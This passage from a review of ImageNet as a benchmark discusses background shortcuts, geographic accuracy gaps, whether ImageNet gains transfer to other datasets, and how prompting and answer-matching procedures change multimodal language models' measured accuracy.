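Natural photographs can also test the effect of backgrounds more directly. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset with two groups of photographs for each kind of animal. One group shows the animal against a common background, such as snow for a polar bear, and the other against a less common one, such as grass. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised about 98% of the polar bears on snow but only 71% of those on grass.

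The backgrounds in these bear photographs are original, so image editing can't explain the drop in accuracy. But the grass may not be the only difference. Bears photographed on grass may be in zoos or farther from the camera, and a white animal stands out more against grass than against snow. CounterAnimal relies on natural variation in backgrounds, so other things that tend to change with the background vary too.

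Most earlier tests had found difficult pictures by looking for ones that ImageNet classifiers got wrong, and models trained on web captions, such as CLIP, had looked much more robust on those pictures. Wang and colleagues suspected that this comparison was unfair because caption-trained models might have shortcuts of their own, so they chose the pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed most. Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers were much less affected.

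This selection method favours the ImageNet classifiers, just as the earlier one favoured CLIP. CLIP might well have done better if the researchers had picked the backgrounds that most confused an ImageNet classifier, so the result doesn't show that training on ImageNet protects better against misleading backgrounds in general. It does show that learning from captions doesn't remove shortcuts, and that a test built around one group of models' failures can make another group look robust.

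Larger CLIP models and models trained on better-quality data lost less accuracy. The researchers also argue from a theoretical analysis that CLIP's training objective does not by itself add robustness. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its varied training images.

### Where ImageNet's pictures come from

Searching the web in only a few languages also affected which countries appear in ImageNet. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shreya Shankar and colleagues estimated where its pictures came from. About 45% of those they could locate came from the United States, compared with about 2% from India and 1% from China.

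Where photographs are taken matters if the same object looks different from place to place. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues tested six publicly available recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from many countries that also records each family's income. The systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photographs from households with incomes below $50 a month than on those from households with more than $3,500. They were 15 to 20 points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

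DeVries and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gaps. Some objects take a different form, such as dish soap that comes as a bar instead of a bottled liquid. Others appear in a different setting, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. Relying on the setting is the same kind of shortcut as using a hob to recognise a kettle. Several of the systems were commercial products with undisclosed training data, so the gaps reflect a skew in web photographs generally, not necessarily one specific to ImageNet.

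### Progress on geographic tests

Richards and colleagues asked whether these gaps close as ImageNet scores rise. They tested 98 models on Dollar Street, which has 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and on GeoDE, which has 61,000 from six world regions. People in the households took and labelled the photographs, so no search engine or vote was involved. To score ordinary classifiers, the researchers matched each dataset's classes to ImageNet's.

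For each test, the researchers fitted a line relating the models' test scores to their ImageNet scores and used its slope as a rate of progress. A slope of 0.53 means that each extra point on ImageNet came with about half a point more on the test.

| Test | What is different about the pictures | Slope | Compared with Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | Taken in homes around the world | 0.53 | 1.0 |
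| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected by the same procedure | 1.18 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| ObjectNet | Set rooms, angles and poses | 1.46 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | Drawings and other artwork | 1.50 | 2.8 |

The researchers report that progress was up to 2.5 times as fast on standard tests as on geographic ones. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rose by an average of 63 points on the sketches, the artwork and ObjectNet, but by 19 points on Dollar Street and 34 on GeoDE.

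The ratio needs some care because a slope in percentage points depends on how hard a test is, as the ImageNet-V2 results showed, and models have more room to improve on tests where early models scored almost nothing. Scores also depend on how classes are matched between datasets. A classifier may have learned a different meaning of "stove" from ImageNet than the one a Dollar Street household uses, and better recognition wouldn't fix that. Average accuracy on these datasets therefore reflects differences in naming and in how the pictures were collected, as well as geography.

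Comparing regions within one dataset avoids much of this, because the collection method and class names are the same everywhere. On Dollar Street, ResNets were on average 14.5 points more accurate on pictures from Europe than on those from Africa, and the gap for the best CLIP model was 17.0 points. On GeoDE, the gaps were smaller: 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. Dollar Street's gaps may also reflect household income, which the comparison does not separate from geography.

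Richards and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between regions on Dollar Street more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a model that recognises few objects anywhere can't have a large gap. But accuracy also rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. On GeoDE, higher scores on the standard tests predicted neither a larger gap nor a smaller one. More training data and larger models did not narrow the gaps.

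Changes to the training method had mixed effects. Training a ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 78.6% and narrowed its gap on GeoDE, but widened its gap on Dollar Street from 15.2 to 16.1 points. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a training picture, narrowed both gaps by only one or two points.

Training on more representative pictures worked better. The researchers took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and used part of Dollar Street to retrain only its last layer, which turns visual features into class names.

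| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| After | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

The 53-point gain on Dollar Street is so large that much of it must come from learning how that dataset uses its class names. GeoDE is a fairer test because the model trained on none of its pictures, and the gap shrank by about two-thirds there too. The earlier layers had evidently learned features that work for households in both regions. At least for these objects, the model had not learned well from ImageNet which of those features go with which name.

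## Whether gains on ImageNet carry over to other tasks

Researchers use ImageNet scores to support three claims about other tasks: that a classifier will score about as well on them, that classifiers will rank in the same order, and that a classifier that gains a point on ImageNet will also gain accuracy on them. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose two classifiers score 70% and 80% on ImageNet, and we then test them on three other tasks.

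| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 70% | 80% | Scores, ranking and gain |
| Task B | 50% | 60% | Ranking and gain |
| Task C | 90% | 90.3% | Ranking only |

The classifier that scores higher on ImageNet is still better on Task C, but few users would notice the improvement. Studies that compare many classifiers usually measure the gain by the slope of a line fitted to their scores on the two tasks. A correlation measures how closely the scores follow the line, or how similar the classifiers' order is on both tasks, so it can be high even when the line is nearly flat.

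### The assumptions behind each claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies validity theory to ImageNet. Psychologists developed this theory to judge which conclusions a test score supports, for example whether a high score on an intelligence test is a good reason to hire someone. On this view, validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a dataset's scores, not of the dataset itself. A conclusion is valid if the scores and some further assumptions imply it and there is evidence for those assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the step from ImageNet scores to conclusions about image classification in general into three inferences.

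The generalisation inference uses a model's error on the test pictures to estimate its error on new pictures of the same kind. This works if the model is independent of the test pictures, the pictures are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. ImageNet has enough, since with 50,000 pictures chance shifts a score of 80% by more than about 0.35 points only one time in twenty. The model's independence from the test pictures is less certain, because researchers have tuned models on them for years, though ImageNet-V2 showed little sign of harm from this. Because the inference holds only within one distribution, it covers only pictures that people found by searching for a name and then voted on.

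The extrapolation inference, from performance on ImageNet to performance on other benchmarks, holds only if models perform similarly on related tasks and other kinds of picture, and if scores on one metric help predict scores on others.

The conceptualisation inference, from benchmarks to the task itself, requires the benchmark's problem to capture the essentials of the task, the pictures to represent their classes, and the metric to reward what counts as success. Freiesleben and Zezulka criticise the contest's top-5 metric on the last point. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It gets none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

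They conclude that ImageNet's rankings carry over to image classification in general, though its absolute scores do not, and that the rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress. However, the other benchmarks they cite for stable rankings, including LAIONet, consist of pictures from the web. We also can't predict the size of a gain from a stable ranking, as Task C shows.

### Twelve datasets from the web

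Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets covering subjects such as food, cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and scenes. Each network learned each new task in three ways.

| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only a new last layer, on top of fixed ImageNet features | 0.99 |
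| All layers, starting from the ImageNet weights | 0.96 |
| From scratch, without ImageNet | 0.55 |

The researchers converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a gain of one percentage point matters more when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of a correct answer, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 4%. They averaged the results over the 12 datasets before calculating the correlation. Averaging reduces the effect of each dataset's peculiarities, so the correlation of 0.99 does not mean that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on each dataset that well.

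The lower correlation for training from scratch depends on the amount of data. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training pictures. On two datasets, one of cars and one of aircraft, starting from ImageNet's weights hardly helped. Inception v4, for example, reached 92.7% on the cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when it started from the ImageNet weights. Networks that did better on ImageNet still did better on these two datasets, so a good architecture can help on other tasks even when the features it learned from ImageNet add little.

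The 0.99 correlation also holds only for networks trained on ImageNet with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used versions that other researchers had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training settings, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but lowered accuracy on the new tasks by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. With fixed features, a small gain on ImageNet could therefore come with a large loss on other tasks. The settings mattered much less when all layers were retrained on the new task.

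### New pictures of the same classes

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether accuracy on familiar pictures predicts accuracy after a distribution shift. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on held-out pictures from its own dataset and on pictures of the same classes from elsewhere. They plotted the results on a scale that converts accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the S-shaped curve Φ in Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty. On this scale, the models usually fell close to a straight line:

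Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The model of skill and difficulty predicts such a line. If each classifier keeps its skill and only the difficulty of the pictures changes, solving for the skill gives

a = √((σ²_old + 1) / (σ²_new + 1))

where σ² is the variance of the pictures' difficulty. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains.

| Training pictures | New pictures | R² |
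|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, tiny pictures in 10 classes | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Camera traps in other places | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | Camera traps in other places | 0.536 |

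Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line for CIFAR-10 but not off it. One exception to the pattern is a dataset of tissue samples, where models that were 95% accurate on samples from the hospitals they had trained on ranged from 50%, the accuracy of guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital.

These results strongly support the claim that gains carry over to new pictures of the same classes, as Recht and colleagues had found when rankings hardly changed on ImageNet-V2. They are much weaker evidence that gains carry over to other tasks, because the satellite and camera-trap models were trained on satellite and camera-trap pictures. The line relates each model's accuracy on one set of these pictures to its accuracy on another set of the same kind, not to ImageNet accuracy.

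### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the methods developed for ImageNet would have looked equally good on a very different dataset. The ImageNot dataset has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. A text-only language model chose the pictures from LAION-5B by comparing their captions with the WordNet definitions of the classes. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

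The researchers trained nine well-known architectures, ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on ImageNot. The architectures ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. When the researchers divided each network's accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

That slope applies to ratios, and the gain is less even when measured in other ways. The table uses the rounded accuracies that Salaudeen and Hardt report for the weakest and strongest networks.

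| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 40% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 85% | 60% |
| Ratio | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Gain in points | 28 | 20 |
| Share of AlexNet's errors removed | 65% | 33% |

A gain of one point on ImageNet came with a gain of about 0.7 points on ImageNot. Wrong labels could explain the smaller reduction in errors, because even a perfect network would be marked wrong on a mislabeled picture.

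The researchers knew which order to expect and could have kept adjusting the training until they got it. To prevent this, they decided in advance which settings they could change and gave every network the same number of attempts. However, each network started from the training recipe that had worked for it on ImageNet, and the newer recipes include techniques such as CutMix that the older ones lack. The experiment therefore compares architectures together with their training recipes, not architectures alone. Some of the networks are also so close in accuracy that another run might reverse their order.

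ImageNot is good evidence that ImageNet's particular classes, crowd workers and labels did not determine which methods performed best. But like the 12 datasets Kornblith and colleagues studied, it consists of pictures that people had put on the web.

### Six datasets from outside the web

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested 19 models on six datasets of pictures that people had taken in order to classify them. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. They retrained every model on each dataset, trying many training settings to get the best result from each model.

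Across all 19 models, accuracy on the new tasks seemed to rise clearly with ImageNet accuracy, but much of that rise came from the weakest models. The table gives the results for models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, with every metric on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
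| Caltech Camera Traps | Name wild animals | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Identify plant diseases | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Name land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Ten more points on ImageNet went with about three more points on the protein images, but half a point or less on four of the other five datasets. A high correlation does not imply a large gain, since the melanoma results had the highest correlation of the six but improved very little.

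The slopes for proteins and camera traps are also uncertain. The standard error of a slope b with correlation r among n models is

(b / r) · √((1 − r²) / (n − 2))

Even if all 19 models had counted, this calculation would give standard errors of about 0.26 for the proteins and 0.15 for the camera traps, so neither slope is clearly different from zero. The same calculation gives standard errors of only about 0.04 for leaf and eye disease, so those slopes are unlikely to be much above 0.1. The evidence that ImageNet gains bring little on some tasks is therefore firmer than the evidence that they bring more on others.

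### Why competition winners make a useful comparison

A line may be flat because the new task is so easy that mediocre models already do about as well as possible, rather than because progress fails to carry over. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A model with middling ImageNet accuracy reaches 99% on it, which leaves better models almost no room to improve.

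To rule this out, they needed to know what score was possible. Four of the six datasets come from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to solve such tasks, often for prizes. If the winners did much better than all the standard models, the task still had room for improvement.

For eye disease, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' grades, where 1 is perfect. It combined several networks and used 88,702 extra pictures. One of its networks, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 on its own. Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from the same architecture after adding training pictures, enlarging them and altering them more in training. These changes raised their models' scores by at least 0.03. ResNet-50 also scored 0.896, while ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

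The slope for this dataset implies that a ten-point gain in ImageNet accuracy would add only about 0.001 on the same measure. Changes in training added roughly thirty times as much.

The winners had more data, but the original 2,930 training pictures also left room for improvement. Fang and colleagues found that stronger changes of colour and shape in the training pictures could account for a gain of 0.03 on their own, without any new photographs.

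The leaf-disease competition fits the same pattern. The winner's three networks, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet and a vision transformer, scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%, though MobileNets are much weaker on ImageNet. Combining them gave 91.3%. The same check isn't possible for EuroSAT, which was not a competition. Every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on EuroSAT, so scores there probably did level off because they had little room to improve. For melanoma, the conclusion depends on the metric: plain accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy more closely than the competition's own measure did.

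Fang and colleagues also found that a training method can raise accuracy on ImageNet without helping on other tasks. RandAugment and AugMix, two ways of altering the pictures during pretraining, raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, but only RandAugment also improved its results on the camera-trap and eye-disease datasets. Changing the pretraining data sometimes helped more. A large CLIP model reached 83.4% on the camera-trap dataset, where all 19 original models stayed below 80%, though it also used stronger augmentation and was larger than most of them.

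### Five hundred random architectures

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 convolutional networks at random, so none had been selected for doing well on ImageNet. The networks came from a family with 16 adjustable parameters, such as the depth and width of each stage, and all needed about the same amount of computation. They trained each network from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, then compared the errors.

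| Relation to ImageNet errors | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Strong, positive | Insects (291 species) |
| Moderate, positive | Coral reefs, skin lesions, CIFAR-100 |
| None | Cracks in concrete |
| Slightly negative | CIFAR-10 |
| Strongly negative | Power lines, natural scenes |

Architectures that did well on ImageNet tended to do relatively poorly on power lines and natural scenes. The result for images of concrete is not very informative, because nearly every network had an error rate below 0.5%.

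Tuggener and colleagues suspected that the number of classes mattered, since the insect dataset has the most classes after ImageNet. They retrained the 500 networks on random selections of ImageNet's classes. With 100 classes, the networks' error rates still correlated very closely with those on the full 1,000, but with two classes the correlation almost disappeared. When they compared each of the other datasets with the version of ImageNet closest to it in number of classes, the average correlation became 2.5 times as high. A researcher designing a network for a task with two classes would therefore learn more from a version of ImageNet with few classes than from the full dataset.

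### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in which models they compare, how they train them and where the pictures come from.

| Study | Models | ImageNet accuracy | Training for the new task | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 convolutional networks | 72–81% | Mostly from ImageNet weights | Web |
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 9 landmark architectures | 57–85% | From scratch | Web |
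| Fang and colleagues | 19 standard models | 57–83% | From ImageNet weights | Not from the web |
| Tuggener and colleagues | 500 random architectures | Not comparable | From scratch | Mixed |

The studies disagree partly because they compare models over different ranges of accuracy. ImageNot's comparison begins with AlexNet, so it includes the large early improvements, and Fang and colleagues also found rising trends when they included their weakest models. Early gains may have carried over widely, and later gains less so.

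The range of ImageNet accuracy cannot explain why Fang and colleagues disagree with Kornblith and colleagues, whose networks all scored above 70%. The training method cannot explain it either, since both groups fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues also repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so having few classes was not enough to weaken the correlation. The two studies' training sets were similar in size, and network size did not explain the results either.

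The main remaining difference is the source of the pictures. Fang and colleagues traced all 12 of the earlier datasets to the web, often to keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Their own six datasets were further from ImageNet on a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ. In the published version, they conclude that ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor for other web datasets but less informative for many other datasets.

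Distance from ImageNet is only part of the explanation. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet but had the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of leaves had almost no slope. Models had the most room to improve on the two datasets with the steepest slopes. Slopes in raw points are smaller near the top of the scale, a problem that Kornblith and colleagues avoided by using log odds. Their correlations are also for averages over 12 datasets, which makes them higher than correlations for single datasets. The contrast between 0.96 and figures like 0.12 therefore overstates the disagreement, though the leaf and eye results would still be exceptions.

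Results on CIFAR-10 also depend heavily on which models are compared. Salaudeen and Hardt trained their nine architectures on it from scratch, and the ranking matched ImageNet's within the margin of error. Tuggener and colleagues did the same with 500 architectures and found a slightly negative relation between performance on the two datasets. The nine are famous because each was a large step forward, and they vary greatly in size. The 500 all need about a thirtieth of ResNet-152's computation per picture and differ only in how they use it. Large gains on ImageNet can carry over even if small differences between equally large networks do not.

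Choosing between two networks half a point apart on ImageNet is much like comparing two of the 500 networks. If the task uses web photographs, a higher ImageNet score is still some reason to choose a network. For microscope or medical images, testing several networks on the task itself is much more reliable. Fang and colleagues found that for four of their six datasets, a model's average result on the other five predicted its rank on that dataset better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

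### Recent vision models

Most of the models in these studies date from before 2023. *BioBench* (2025) later tested 46 pretrained vision transformers on nine ecology tasks, with 3.1 million images from drones, microscopes, camera traps and other sources. The researchers kept each model's features fixed and trained a simple classifier on top. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the results. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the results was 0.55 for all 46 models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet.

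*BioBench* reports that ImageNet ranks the wrong model first in 22% of comparisons, or 30% among the stronger models. These percentages are close to (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation. That formula is correct for Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the same order. If ρ is the more common Spearman correlation, the share of wrong choices would usually be nearer 31% and 36%. In either case, ImageNet picks the better model more often than chance, even among strong models, but it is wrong too often for biologists to rely on it.

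Researchers still treat small gains on ImageNet as evidence of general ability. *ViT-5* (2026) introduces a vision transformer that reaches 86.0% when trained only on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the previous best of its kind. The paper calls its consistent ImageNet improvements "strong evidence" of better representation learning. A gap of 0.6 points on 50,000 pictures is larger than chance would usually produce, so the new model probably is better on ImageNet-like pictures. If the slopes that Fang and colleagues measured still apply, the same gap would correspond to about 0.2 points on protein images and 0.03 or less on four of the other datasets. ImageNot's results suggest about 0.4 points on other web pictures. These estimates are rough, because none of the studies included models this recent.

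Other evidence on whether gains carry over is also mixed. Background gaps tended to shrink as ImageNet accuracy rose, but accuracy on household photographs from around the world improved much more slowly than ImageNet accuracy.

Even within ImageNet, the ranking of models depends on the kind of picture. Volkov and colleagues marked objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture. On all single-class pictures, the supervised classifier EfficientNetV2 scores 89% under the corrected labels, compared with 76% for the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL. On the 284 that require reading, Qwen3-VL scores 92% and EfficientNetV2 82%. EVA-02, another supervised classifier, scores 95% on these pictures, so training on ImageNet's labels does not by itself prevent a model from using text. Toys, drawings and other depictions also narrow the gap, lowering EfficientNetV2's accuracy by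 ten points and that of GPT-5.4, another multimodal model, by only two.

### How the test procedure affects language models

Multimodal language models answer in free text, so researchers have to decide what to ask them and how to match each reply to a class. In a March 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 31,250 validation photographs from 625 classes, leaving out most of the wild animals.

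One procedure lists all 1,000 class names in the prompt and accepts only answers that exactly match one of them. Models often answer with a name that is not on the list, even when told to choose from it. A second procedure uses a text encoder to convert such answers into numbers and matches each one to the class name with the most similar numbers. Researchers can also leave out the list, let the model answer freely and match every answer this way. The table gives accuracy on the original labels.

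| Model | List, exact match | List, closest name | No list, closest name | Answers not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

LLaVA-OneVision gains almost 19 points without any change to the model. The procedure also affects the ranking. InternVL3.5 is well ahead of LLaVA-OneVision with a list and slightly behind it without one. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy also changed with the number and order of pictures in a request.

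Many studies use multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o chose the ImageNet label 99.6% of the time when the other three options were random classes. Such questions can require little knowledge of dogs, for example, if the options are a whippet, a container ship, a strawberry and a kettle. GPT-4o scored 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names.

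These differences help explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. According to Kisel and colleagues, one group counted every answer outside the list as wrong and found that language models did far worse than CLIP. Another used multiple-choice questions and found that the models came close to CLIP or beat it.

The procedure matters much less for the gap between the best models. EVA-02 scored 90.1% on the same pictures, 14 points more than GPT-4o with its best procedure. Matching answers to the closest name gave GPT-4o only one extra point. Correcting the labels narrowed the gap to about 8 points, so wrong and incomplete labels accounted for more of GPT-4o's apparent weakness than the handling of its answers.

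Some of the remaining 8 points may come from vocabulary, because a language model has to work out what ImageNet means by each class from its name alone. For one picture that annotators had settled on calling "albatross", GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) argues for testing these models without a fixed list of classes, by asking, for example, what the main object in a picture is. This is closer to how people use the models, but someone still has to decide whether an answer like "seagull" is correct.

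Researchers could instead show the model labelled examples in the prompt. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that comparisons with CLIP overlook these models' ability to learn from such examples. Including them would make the comparison with supervised classifiers more equal, but could also teach the model ImageNet's labelling conventions.

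ImageNet accuracy may not track progress among language models very well either. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o led Qwen3-VL by almost 8 points. When Volkov and colleagues later tested models on all 1,000 classes, the newer GPT-5.4 led Qwen3-VL by less than 2 points on the original labels. This does not show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o at recognising objects, because the added classes are mostly wild animals and the prompts may have differed. Comparing the two on ImageNet would require testing both on the same pictures with the same procedure.
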